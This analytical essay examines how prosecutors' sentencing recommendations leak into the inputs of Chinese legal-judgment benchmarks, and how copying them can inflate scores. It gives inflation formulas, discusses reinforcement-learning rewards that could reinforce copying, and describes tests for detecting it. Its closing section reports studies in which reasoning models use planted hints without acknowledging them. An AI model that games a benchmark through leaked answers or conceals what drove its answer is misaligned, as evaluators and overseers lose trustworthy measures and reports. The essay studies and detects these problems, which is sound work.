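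The model is meant to detect that 55 months is too long for a first-time offender who surrendered. But the fact field still contains the prosecutor's recommendation of less than a year, so a model could report an error by comparing the two terms, without considering the surrender. It could also use the recommendation to estimate roughly what the correct term should be. This is an inference from a single record, and a model could still reason properly from the surrender, which is also in the facts. Finding out which approach models take would require rerunning the test without the recommendation.

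### How common recommendations are

The twelve sample fact fields printed in these papers give a first impression. Six are in AR-BENCH's appendix, four in MultiJustice and two in *JPO*. One includes a sentencing recommendation. Four open with the prosecution's allegations, the riskier starting point, but three of those contain no recommendation.

These samples are far too few to estimate how often the leak occurs. The researchers chose them to illustrate other things and shortened some, which could have removed a recommendation. They do show that the leak occurs in at least one dataset and that an opening such as "the prosecution alleges" is not enough to identify it.

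Kang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Hou and Zeng do not report how many of their records contain a recommendation. Without those counts, one can only identify what the share of affected records depends on. An exact recommendation reaches the fact field only if the prosecution made one, the judgment states it among the allegations, and the extraction rule starts early enough to include it. The share is the product of the proportions of cases that meet each condition, if each proportion is measured among the cases that meet the previous condition.

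Limits on input length change this share very little. Kang and colleagues keep only the first 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) of each input. This could remove the recommendation from a long record, since it tends to come after the account of the crime, but the limit affects about 4.2 per cent of the CAIL2018 cases they use and less than 0.1 per cent of those in JPO-Dataset.

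### Why newer judgments add to the risk

The age of a dataset matters because exact recommendations used to be uncommon. Multiplying the official figures for the share of cases under the plea leniency system and the share of recommendations that were determinate gives a rough estimate of how common they were. If the two shares can be combined this way, about 5.7 per cent of cases had an exact recommendation in January 2019 (0.209 × 0.273), and at least 87 per cent had one in 2023 (0.90 × 0.972).

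The estimate has the same flaws as the official figures and excludes recommendations made outside the plea leniency system. But the roughly fifteenfold increase is too large for those flaws to explain.

Suppose, using invented proportions, that half of all judgments state the recommendation among the allegations and that the extraction rule starts early enough to include it in half of those. An exact recommendation would then appear in about 1.4 per cent of fact fields from January 2019 and about 22 per cent of those from 2023. With the same extraction rule, a test set of 20,396 cases, the size of JPO-Dataset's, would contain roughly 290 affected records if drawn from January 2019 and 4,460 if drawn from 2023.

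Judging only by the age of its cases, CAIL2018 should be the least affected by exact recommendations. It may still contain some, because prosecutors also recommended sentences before the reform. MultiJustice spans more than two decades but includes only about three years after the reform, so any exact recommendations are likely to cluster in its most recent cases. A count for each year would show this pattern, which a single overall percentage would hide.

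ChJGBench and JPO-Dataset consist entirely of judgments from after the reform. Hu and colleagues deliberately included more of the rarer charges. Under their formula, two charges that made up 90 and 10 per cent of the available cases would make up about 80 and 20 per cent of the sample. Prosecutors may recommend a range for uncommon offences, so their sample may contain slightly fewer exact recommendations than a random sample from the same years.

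Benchmarks are worth refreshing because laws and sentencing standards change, and because a language model may have seen older judgments during training. Hu and colleagues suggest rerunning their construction process periodically to add new cases. But exact recommendations were rare before the reform and are usual in recent cases. If the input includes the prosecution's requests, replacing older judgments with recent ones will therefore put an exact recommendation in more of the inputs. Prison-term scores could then rise between versions even if models had become no better at working out a sentence from the facts.

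## How much copying can raise a score

Copying a recommendation raises a model's score by the difference between the copied answer's score and the score the model would have received without the recommendation. Both scores depend on the scoring rule. If the prosecution recommends 12 months and the court imposes 10, a model that copies the recommendation can receive anything from zero to full marks, depending on the rule.

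### Scoring one near miss

In the formulas below, A is the predicted term and B is the term the court imposed, both in months.

The strictest rule is exact match, under which 12 is wrong. Kang and colleagues consider exact matching "often too strict" for sentences. A looser rule accepts any answer within a set percentage of the true sentence. The copied answer is off by 20 per cent, so it fails if the tolerance is 10 per cent and passes if it is 20.

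When a benchmark asks only for the right band of terms, the score from copying the prosecutor's recommendation depends on where the bands begin and end. If one band runs from ten to twelve months, a copied answer can be two months off and still count as fully correct. But if the band below ends at nine, answering ten for a nine-month sentence gets no credit, although it is only one month off.

*RLJP* (2025), which describes a system that combines language models with logical rules, reports accuracy and macro-F1 for prison terms. A band's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of the model's predictions of that band that are correct) and its recall (the share of the band's cases that the model identifies). Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores, with each band weighted equally regardless of how many cases it contains.

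JuDGE, the benchmark in which models write whole judgments, gives partial credit. Su and colleagues score the term and the fine separately with this rule:

score = 1 − |A − B| / max(A, B)

The copied answer scores 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. For fines, A and B are amounts of money, so copying a recommended 5,000 yuan when the court imposed 4,000 scores 0.80. An output that the scoring program cannot parse scores zero. ChJGBench uses the same rule for fines and for terms measured in months. Jin and colleagues' relative accuracy is based on percentage error and gives the first copied answer 0.80.

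Some rules compare logarithms, so the ratio between two terms matters more than the gap in months. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, set out the rule for LawBench:

score = 1 − |ln(A + 1) − ln(B + 1)| / ln 216

Here the copied answer scores 0.97. The CAIL2018 competition used the same difference in logarithms, according to *Overview of CAIL2018*. Cui and colleagues explain that a difference of up to 0.2 received full marks, each further step of 0.2 removed a fifth of the full mark, and a difference above 1 received no marks. The difference between 12 and 10 months is 0.17, so the copied answer receives full marks.

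Measures with the same name can differ. *Agents on the Bench* (2024) also uses a "normalized log distance", but it takes the logarithm of the gap in months:

distance = log(|A − B| + 1) / log(maximum possible difference + 1)

If the largest possible gap is 216 months, the copied answer is 0.20 away from perfect, compared with 0.03 under LawBench's rule.

| Scoring rule | Score for answering 12 months when the court imposed 10 |
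|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 |
| Within 10 per cent | 0 |
| Within 20 per cent | 1 |
| Bands, with ten to twelve months as one band | 1 |
| Relative accuracy | 0.80 |
| JuDGE and ChJGBench | 0.83 |
| LawBench | 0.97 |
| CAIL2018 competition | 1 |

A lenient scoring rule gives more credit to copied answers that miss, but also to wrong answers from models that don't copy. The second effect usually matters more, because it leaves copying less room to raise the score. In the LawBench results that Hu, Xiao and colleagues report, the legal language model DISC-LawLLM-7B scored only 0.054 for law articles and 0.127 for charges, but 0.670 for sentences. DeepSeek-R1 had the best sentence score, 0.891, which is about what a model would get by answering 19 months every time the court imposed ten. Copying could therefore add at most 0.11 to DeepSeek-R1's score.

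### The inflation formula

Let q be the share of test cases in which a model copies the recommendation. Let s_copy be its average score on those cases and s_base the average score it earns by working from the facts. Its overall score is then:

score = q × s_copy + (1 − q) × s_base

Without copying, the model would have scored s_base. Subtracting that from the overall score gives the inflation:

inflation = q × (s_copy − s_base)

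Suppose a model copies the recommendation in 80 per cent of cases, and the court imposed exactly the recommended term in 95 per cent of those. In the rest, the copied answer scores 0.83 under JuDGE's rule. Then s_copy is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.83, or about 0.99. If s_base is 0.60, the overall score is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60, or about 0.91. Copying therefore inflates the score by about 0.31, roughly a third of the reported score. These inputs are invented, although the 95 per cent match rate is in line with recent adoption rates.

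The next table applies the same copying to three scoring rules. The unaided scores are again illustrative.

| Rule | s_copy | s_base | Score when q = 0.8 | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| JuDGE | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| LawBench | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The same copying therefore inflates an exact-match score five times as much as a LawBench score. It can raise scores for fines more than scores for prison terms, because models predict fines less accurately. If a model's unaided score for fines were 0.50 under JuDGE's rule, copying would inflate it by 0.39.

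Here q is the share of records in which the model copies a recommendation, which may be smaller than the share whose fact fields contain one. If 80 per cent of records contain a recommendation and the model copies half of them, q is 0.4 and the inflation in the JuDGE example falls to 0.16.

The inflation formula also assumes that the cases where the model copies are no easier than the others. Strictly, s_base should be the model's unaided score on those cases. Most plea leniency cases involve minor offences with short sentences, which a model may predict more accurately than average. If the model would have scored 0.75 on them unaided, the inflation in the JuDGE example is 0.19.

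Copying the prosecutor's recommendation may even be more accurate than the best possible prediction from the facts. Jin and colleagues estimated how much sentences for intentional injury vary for reasons outside their equation. They calculated that even a model with the correct weights could not exceed a relative accuracy of 83.61 per cent for minor injuries or 95.13 per cent for serious ones. A recommendation can reflect some of the variation that the equation treats as random, particularly if the prosecutor cleared the figure with the judge beforehand.

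### The copy-only baseline

A copy-only baseline is a simple rule that outputs the recommended sentence when the fact field contains one and a fixed guess, such as the most common term, when it does not. If r is the share of records with an exact recommendation and g is the average score of the fixed guess, the baseline earns:

score = r × s_copy + (1 − r) × g

Suppose the fixed guess scores 0.40 under JuDGE's rule. The baseline then beats a model that scores 0.60 from the facts once about 34 per cent of records contain an exact recommendation. If 80 per cent of records contain one, the baseline scores 0.87.

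The value of 0.40 is an assumption, but it is close to what some trained systems achieve. *JUSTICE* (Wu, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports prison-term scores of 0.32 to 0.39 for three older neural methods tested on JuDGE, with about 2,000 training cases.

### When the recommendation is a range

A range recommendation helps less under JuDGE's rule. Suppose the prosecution recommends six to twelve months and the copier always answers nine. The copier scores 0.67 if the court imposes six months, 1 if it imposes nine and 0.75 if it imposes twelve. If the court is equally likely to choose any whole number of months in the range, the average score is 0.83, the highest that any single guess can achieve.

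With q at 0.8 and s_base at 0.60, the overall score is 0.78 and the inflation is 0.18, a little over half of what exact recommendations produced. Under exact match, the copier would be right only one time in seven. Under LawBench's rule, scores hardly differ between the two kinds of recommendation, since always answering nine earns an average of 0.97.

These figures depend on where in the range courts tend to sentence. If courts always chose the lower or upper limit, each half the time, the average under JuDGE's rule would fall to 0.71. A copier that had seen enough training cases could learn where courts tend to sentence and change its guess.

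### What the published scores rule out

The formula also works in reverse. With a reported score and assumed values for s_base and s_copy, it gives the share of cases in which a model could have copied:

q = (score − s_base) / (s_copy − s_base)

JuDGE has the most useful published results for this purpose, because several teams have used the same 501 test cases and scoring rule. Wu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba. Their system, JUSTICE, retrieves relevant statutes and a similar past case, drafts a preliminary verdict and then writes the judgment. Judge-R1 uses an agent to search for legal sources and reinforcement learning to improve the writing. *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests Judge-R1 with two smaller Qwen models.

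| Benchmark | Model | Prison term | Fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuDGE | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.638 | 0.512 | Wu and colleagues |
| JuDGE | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.669 | 0.553 | Wu and colleagues |
| JuDGE | Qwen2.5-7B, with retrieved statutes and cases | 0.677 | 0.557 | Wu and colleagues |
| JuDGE | Qwen2.5-7B, with JUSTICE | 0.709 | 0.597 | Wu and colleagues |
| JuDGE | Qwen2.5-3B, with Judge-R1 | 0.663 | 0.486 | Su, Chen and colleagues |
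| JuDGE | Qwen3-4B, with Judge-R1 | 0.657 | 0.514 | Su, Chen and colleagues |
| ChJGBench | GPT-5.4 | 0.748 | 0.574 | Hu and colleagues |
| ChJGBench | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.786 | 0.611 | Hu and colleagues |

If nearly every JuDGE record contained an exact recommendation and models copied them all, prison-term and fine scores would both be close to 1. The highest scores in the table are far below that, so these models cannot have copied exact recommendations in most cases.

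For JUSTICE, an s_base of 0.60 and an s_copy of 0.99 give (0.709 − 0.60) / (0.99 − 0.60), or about 0.28. On those assumptions, the system copied an exact recommendation in at most 28 per cent of cases. The true share could be zero, since JUSTICE could have reached its score from the facts alone.

The limit depends heavily on the assumed s_base:

| Assumed unaided score | Largest q for prison terms (JUSTICE, 0.709) | Largest q for fines (JUSTICE, 0.597) |
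|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.28 | None |

If the unaided score on fines, s_base, is 0.60, copying cannot have raised the reported score, which is lower. Nobody has measured s_base on JuDGE with all recommendations removed. Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.638 without fine-tuning, which seems to support a value of at least 0.60, but some of that score could also come from copying.

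Wu and colleagues print a burglary case whose fact description contains no recommendation. The court imposed six months and a fine of 2,000 yuan. The system that only retrieved statutes and cases predicted ten months and 3,000 yuan, which scores 0.60 for the term and 0.67 for the fine. JUSTICE's preliminary verdict was seven months and 2,000 yuan, which scores 0.86 and 1. Ordinary errors of a few months are enough to produce the published averages.

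The fine scores provide a second check, because copying whole recommendations would raise both the term and fine scores. With an unaided fine score of 0.50, JUSTICE could have copied fines in at most 20 per cent of cases. This limit does not apply to recommendations that specify a term but leave the fine open, as in the money-laundering record from AR-BENCH.

The limit is also higher when prosecutors recommend a range. If copied answers scored only 0.83, as in the range example, it would rise from 28 to 47 per cent.

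JuDGE's extraction rule and the age of many of its judgments suggest that few of its records contain a recommendation. The scores are consistent with this but cannot confirm it, because a system may not copy every recommendation it sees. If it copied only half of them, a q of 0.28 would be compatible with recommendations in 56 per cent of records.

ChJGBench is harder to interpret because its judgments are recent and its input includes the Background part, where a recommendation is likely to appear. Under the same assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.786 would allow q to be as high as 0.48. But Gemini is much larger than the models tested on JuDGE and probably has a higher unaided score. If its unaided score were 0.70, the largest possible q would fall to 0.30. The gap between the two benchmarks could come from better models, different cases or the extra input, and the published averages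 are not enough to separate these causes.

### Rankings and averages

Leakage can change which model ranks first, because some models may copy more often than others and so gain more from it. Suppose 30 per cent of records contain an exact recommendation. One model scores 0.64 when predicting from the facts and copies a tenth of these recommendations, while another scores 0.58 and copies nine-tenths. Under JuDGE's rule, the first scores 0.65 overall and the second 0.69, although the second is worse at predicting sentences from the facts.

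Published differences between methods are small enough for copying to matter. JUSTICE beats the best competing method on the same Qwen model by 0.032 for prison terms. A model starting from that method's score of 0.677 could gain as much by copying exact recommendations in a tenth of the cases, or about 50 of the 501. Nothing in the results indicates that JUSTICE did this, and Wu and colleagues attribute its lead to the preliminary verdict. Removing that step cut its prison-term score to 0.553.

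Equal copying also shrinks the differences between models. If two models would score 0.70 and 0.60 from the facts alone, and both copy in 80 per cent of cases, their scores can differ only on the remaining 20 per cent. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, which could easily be due to chance in a test of this size.

An average also hides where a score came from. A model could score 0.68 on prison terms by doing about equally well on all kinds of case, or by scoring 0.60 on four-fifths of the cases and 0.99 on the fifth where it copies the recommendation. The second model would do worse on new cases without recommendations.

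By the same formula, scores could also rise when a benchmark moves to newer judgments. With the invented proportions used earlier (1.4 per cent of fact fields affected in January 2019 and 22 per cent in 2023), a model that scores 0.60 without the recommendations would score 0.61 on the older cases and 0.69 on the newer ones if it copied every recommendation.

Macro-F1 can exaggerate the effect of a small leak. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases in ten bands, and the model gets none of the ten cases in the rarest band right. If five of those ten records include the recommended term and the model copies it correctly, accuracy rises by 0.005, but the band's F1 rises from zero to 0.67, which adds about 0.07 to macro-F1. Large differences between the two measures also have causes other than leakage. *RLJP* reports average gains over the next-best model of 1.43 per cent in accuracy and 14.98 per cent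 in macro-F1.

Repeating a test does not reveal whether copying has raised the score. Hu and colleagues ran each model on ChJGBench three times, and the standard deviation of the prison-term scores was never above 0.004. But every run uses the same fact fields, so a model that consistently copies the recommendations in them will get a stable score that is still too high.

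## How to tell whether a model is copying

A model that copies "ten months" from the prosecution's request gives the same answer as a model that works out ten months from the facts. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the input and see how the answers change. The most useful change depends partly on how the model came to copy.

### Three routes to a copied answer

The simplest way for a model to copy is from the prompt, which requires no training on legal cases. In Zhang's case, the last sentence of the fact field includes "ten months' imprisonment". A general-purpose language model given this text repeats the number or moves its estimate towards it.

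A model can also learn to copy the prosecutor's recommendation during fine-tuning, when developers continue training it on pairs of fact fields and court decisions. JuDGE provides 2,004 such pairs. Fine-tuning raises the probability the model gives to the court's decision, using any feature of the input that helps. If the recommended and imposed terms agree in most training records, copying the number is much easier to learn than the effect of a confession or an earlier conviction. Older classifiers that sort prison terms into bands could also learn to associate "recommends ten months" with the right band.

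Reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit. In this kind of training, the model produces answers, a formula scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kang and colleagues use this reward for prison terms in their training method, JPO:

reward = exp(−k × |predicted − true| / true)

The constant k sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If k is 1 and the court imposed ten months, an answer of eight months earns 0.82, and an answer of ten earns 1 whether the model reasoned its way to it or copied the prosecutor's recommendation.

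JPO also rewards consistency between the charge and the sentence by estimating how common each prison term is for the charge and giving more credit to common terms. This would count against a copied answer only if the prosecutor had asked for an unusual term.

Su and colleagues train Judge-R1 with a reward that includes JuDGE's scoring rule for terms and fines. The reward is 60 per cent legal correctness (which also covers statutes and charges), 30 per cent resemblance to the real judgment, and 10 per cent quality of reasoning. The reasoning score is meant to discourage shortcuts, but it measures only length and repetition. A long, varied argument that ended with the prosecutor's recommended sentence could therefore get full marks for reasoning.

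During training, Judge-R1 writes 16 judgments for each case and compares each one's reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 judgments in Zhang's case copy the recommended ten months, the other twelve give eight months, and all are otherwise equally good. Under JuDGE's rule, the copied terms score 1 and the others 0.8. The copies have an advantage of about +1.7 and the others −0.6, so training makes copying more likely. Because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards, the advantages would be almost the same if the copies had scored only 0.02 higher than the others instead of 0.2.

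Neither paper shows that its models encountered recommendations in training, and Judge-R1's results suggest that its models rarely did. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the full system scored about 0.02 higher than ordinary fine-tuning on prison terms and about 0.01 lower on fines. If the reward had taught the model to copy the recommended prison term and fine in most cases, both scores should have risen sharply.

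A reward can also cover the steps before the predicted term. In Chen and colleagues' system, which retrieves legal sources to predict sentences, one language model extracts sentencing factors and a second rates them. They chose the second model from three candidates because its ratings agreed best with those of legal experts on 200 cases. This rewards a model for identifying Zhang's confession and the returned laptop, although it could list both and still copy the prosecutor's recommended term.

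### Comparing scores and counting matches

The easiest test is to compare a model's scores on records with and without a recommendation. A higher score on records with one is consistent with copying, but those records are probably easier to predict anyway, since most plea leniency cases involve minor offences and short terms.

Running the model again with the recommendations deleted helps show whether it scores higher on records with a recommendation because it copies or because those cases are easier. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on those records and 0.62 on the rest. If the first score falls to 0.68 after the deletion, the recommendations account for 0.12 of the gap, and easier cases may explain the remaining 0.06.

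Another test counts how often the model's answer exactly matches the recommended term. A high match rate proves little by itself, because a model that predicted courts perfectly would also match most recommendations. The useful comparison is with the match rate when the model cannot see the recommendation:

share copied = (match rate with it − match rate without it) / (1 − match rate without it)

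If a model matches the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the input includes it and 25 per cent when it doesn't, the formula gives an estimated copying rate of (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 60 per cent. This assumes that whenever the model doesn't copy, it answers as it would have without the recommendation. The formula also misses partial influence, such as a move from seven months to nine when the prosecution asked for ten.

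Cases in which the court rejected the recommendation are more revealing, because the prosecutor's number and the correct answer differ. A model that gives the prosecutor's number in those cases is wrong, so accurate prediction cannot explain the match. Such cases are rare, however. If 80 per cent of a 501-case test set had an exact recommendation and courts followed 95 per cent of those recommendations, only about 20 cases would be left, and they would be unusual ones.

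### Editing the recommendation

A counterfactual edit avoids this shortage by creating the disagreement. The researcher changes the recommended number, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. A consistent change in the answers must then come from the number. One way to measure it is:

pull = (new answer − old answer) / (new recommendation − old recommendation)

A pull of 1 means that the model follows the number exactly, and a pull of 0 means that it ignores it.

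The table compares how three imaginary models respond to several edits to Zhang's record. The first copies the recommendation. The second follows the sentencing steps described earlier, which take Zhang from a baseline of twelve months to 9.6. The third gives 70 per cent weight to those steps and 30 per cent to the recommendation. All three round to whole months.

| Version of Zhang's record | Copies | Works from the facts | Mixes the two |
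|---|---|---|---|
| Original, recommending ten months | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recommendation changed to twenty months | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Recommendation changed to eleven months | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Recommendation deleted | Fixed guess | 10 | 10 |
| Confession and return of the property deleted, recommendation still ten months | 10 | 13 | 12 |

The original record does not distinguish the three models. Changing the recommendation from ten months to twenty does, with pulls of 1, 0 and 0.3. Changing it to eleven does not reveal the mixed model's pull because of rounding, so small edits need many records. The last row tests the influence of the facts by removing the two mitigating factors. Only the earlier conviction then adjusts the baseline, so the term should rise to 12 × 1.1 = 13.2 months. A model that still predicts ten gives too little weight to the facts.

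Large and small edits have different weaknesses. A model that would copy a recommendation of ten months might dismiss twenty because it is so high for this theft, so a pull of zero on the large edit doesn't show that the model isn't copying. A real judge could hardly call eleven months clearly inappropriate and would probably impose it, so a model that changes its answer to eleven may be predicting the court correctly. The test can show that a model depends on the recommendation, but whether that is a fault depends on what the benchmark claims to measure.

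An edited record also has no known correct answer, because no court ruled on it. Researchers should therefore compare the model's answers with each other rather than with the sentence imposed in the original case.

*CRoS* (2026), which tests whether language models admit to using hints, selects questions that a model answers correctly without help and then adds a hint towards a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. A sentencing version of this test would start with cases in which the model predicts the correct term with the prosecutor's recommendation removed, and then insert an incorrect recommendation.

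*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gives true, flipped and placebo labels to language models acting as evaluators. The equivalent placebo for Zhang would be a line such as "The prosecution recommends a sentence in accordance with the law." If that line alone changes the answer, the model is reacting to the mention of a recommendation as well as to the number. Researchers should also run the unedited record several times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

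If a system looks up past cases, editing the fact field may change which cases it retrieves, and the new cases may have different sentences. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the outcomes and facts of past cases pushed models' decisions in opposite directions. Unless the researcher keeps the retrieved cases fixed, the measured effect of the edit could be too high or too low.

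### Taking away the facts or the recommendation

Recommendation-only input removes the facts of the case and leaves only the text stating what the prosecution requested. Given that part of Zhang's record, any competent model would probably answer ten months and 5,000 yuan. A high score across a benchmark would show that the benchmark's recommendations are enough to produce the answers, but not that the model relies on them when it also has the facts.

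Stripping at test time means deleting the prosecutors' recommendations from the test cases and running the same model on the remaining text. If the model was not trained on the benchmark, the drop in its score is a fair estimate of how much the recommendations contributed.

If a model has been fine-tuned, the fall in performance when recommendations are deleted is harder to interpret. If nearly every training record ended with a recommendation, the model may do badly on records without one simply because they differ from its training data. The fall would then overstate how much the model needs recommendations to predict sentences. It could also understate this need if the defence's reply repeats the recommended term and the researcher deletes only the prosecution's statement of it.

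Stripping before training means removing the recommendations from the training records as well as the test records, then training a new model. The new model's score measures what the same method can achieve from the facts alone, which is the unaided score used in the inflation formula. Even if the new model scores almost as high as the old one, the old one could still have copied in most cases, because the new model may have learned another way to reach similar answers.

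### The UK Employment Tribunal study

Watson and colleagues ran several of these tests on judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their study provides the best measured before-and-after scores for leakage in legal judgment prediction. It covers 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, and the model predicts whether the worker won, lost or got another result, such as permission to proceed.

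The models received a description of the claim, usually a few words long, and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 tokens, rather than whole judgments. Language models wrote both, and the prompt for the factual summaries was designed to leave out the outcome. Even so, at least one of two legally trained annotators found that the text revealed the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6 per cent).

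All but one of the trained classifiers scored higher on the leaky claims than on the clean ones. The exception was a model that used single words, and Watson and colleagues suggest that it could not detect giveaway phrases such as "judgment for claimant".

They then studied their best word-based classifier, which used 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model marked 200 of these (4 per cent) as likely to reveal the outcome, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". The researchers used these 200 phrases for three further tests.

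| What the classifier could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| The 200 leaking phrases alone | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, the 200 masked at test time | 60.85 |
| The 200 removed before training | 61.62 |

The leaking phrases alone were almost enough to predict the judgment. A classifier given only these phrases outscored two legal experts, who scored about 51 with the full summaries. Yet masking the phrases at test time lowered the original classifier's score by only 1.42 points, and retraining without them reduced the drop to 0.65 points.

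These results are consistent if the rest of the text contains much of the same information as the leaking phrases. The original classifier used those phrases but could work without them. A researcher who ran only the leaking-phrases test would have greatly overestimated how much the classifier depended on them.

The list of 200 phrases is not very reliable, so the small losses may also mean that the masking missed some leaks. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73 per cent of them. The language model that compiled the list agreed with the doctoral candidate on 67 per cent and with the professor on 53 per cent, little better than a coin toss. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of an ordinary wage claim, so it may reveal the type of dispute more than the result.

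The differences are also small for a test of this size. If macro-F1 varied like simple accuracy, a score of 62 on 1,128 claims would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. The comparison is more precise than that because the classifiers were tested on the same claims, but a difference of 0.65 points could still be due to chance.

The tribunal study involves civil claims with three possible outcomes and no prison terms or fines, so its numbers do not transfer directly to Chinese sentencing. A recommendation is easier to identify than an indirect phrase such as "claimant failed to", and it usually appears in one place. It is also harder to replace, because many phrases can hint that a worker lost, but little in Zhang's record apart from the recommendation points to exactly ten months. If a model copies recommendations, removing them should lower its score by more than the 1.42 points in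 the tribunal study.

### What has been tested on language models

No published study appears to have measured how a language model's sentence changes when researchers change or remove the prosecutor's recommended term. The closest work is in court simulations and experiments on anchoring.

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SimCourt, a simulated Chinese criminal trial in which language models play the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and stenographer. The system receives the indictment, the evidence and the defendant's details. In one firearms case, the simulated prosecutor recommends ten months, as the human prosecutor did in the real trial. The printed excerpt doesn't show whether the indictment contained that number or the model arrived at it independently.

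SimCourt predicted prison terms more accurately with the simulated trial (average relative error 0.350) than without it (0.413). Part of the improvement could come from the prosecutor's proposed term, but removing the trial also removes the questioning, the evidence stage and the defence's arguments. A test of the recommendation's effect would keep the trial and change only the proposed term.

Researchers have made such controlled changes in other simulated courts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, varied the judge's attitude, the order of the evidence and the pressure of public opinion, but civil cases have no prosecutor or prison term. In an experiment described in Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, an AI prosecutor and an AI defence argued before an AI judge, and the amount of argument from one side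 was varied. The arguments substantially shaped the judge's conclusions. A sentencing recommendation could plausibly do the same, although, unlike an argument, it may come without reasons.

The closest sentencing experiment uses a random number. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of written answers. They adapted a dice experiment that Englich and her colleagues had run on lawyers. They gave Jev the total of two thrown dice, then had it judge a shoplifting case on a scale from three to nine months. They collected 500 responses for each total from two to twelve.

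Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months when the total was three and 6.55 months when it was nine. The difference was 0.30 months, compared with 2.53 months in the human experiment. On the pull measure, Jev's sentences moved by 0.05 months for each month of difference in the anchor, and the lawyers' sentences moved by 0.42 months.

The dice moved Jev's sentences only slightly, but this is only weak evidence that models would ignore a prosecutor's recommendation, which, unlike a dice roll, is relevant to the sentence. The scale also limited answers to between three and nine months. Jev reported low confidence throughout, averaging at most 17.6 per cent, so its sentences near the middle of the scale may partly reflect probability spread over the whole range.

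Other anchoring experiments give mixed results. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) put a number before a factual question and found that GPT-3's revised estimate matched it exactly 67 per cent of the time. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that numerical hints consistently biased the stronger GPT models it tested. Among newer studies, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in those trained to reason at length. But Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the number.

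Confidence may explain some of the disagreement. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted an anchor when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. Prison terms are hard to predict and often have several plausible answers, so a model may well be unsure about them. That would make anchoring likely in sentencing, though nobody has tested this with prosecutors' recommendations.

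Counting exact matches would detect copying but mostly miss anchoring, whereas the edit test would detect both.

### Whether the written reasoning gives it away

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can include an admission of copying, such as "the prosecution recommends ten months, so I will choose ten". Experiments with planted hints suggest that such admissions are common but far from reliable.

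*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints towards a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Young set out to extend work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

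Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge may have counted more statements as acknowledgements. The choice of judge makes a large difference. The overall rate was 82.6 per cent under a second method, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three models.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on its type. When a hint influenced their answers, models acknowledged it 79.4 per cent of the time if it was a claim to have seen the answer key without permission, but only 53.9 per cent of the time if it was a professor's opinion. A prosecutor's recommendation is probably more like the professor's opinion, because it comes from an official with relevant expertise.

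A correct hint may be even less likely to appear in the reasoning. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logical puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful hints less than 2 per cent. Most recommendations in a benchmark would be helpful hints, because courts usually adopt them. If the puzzle result carries over to sentencing, the reasoning would be least likely to reveal copying in the cases where copying raises the score.

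Researchers also need access to the model's private reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the private reasoning of 12 open-weight models with their visible answers. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, the model mentioned the hint only in its private reasoning, and in 11.8 per cent it mentioned it nowhere. Someone who read only the finished judgments of a system like Judge-R1 could therefore miss most admissions of copying.

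Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation may omit a hint the model used without being misleading, because a short written explanation has to leave out much of what happens inside the model. To test this, they sampled many explanations for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it in at least one of 16 explanations in nearly 90 per cent of cases. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent. When the hint was hidden in metadata, sampling more explanations barely raised the rate.

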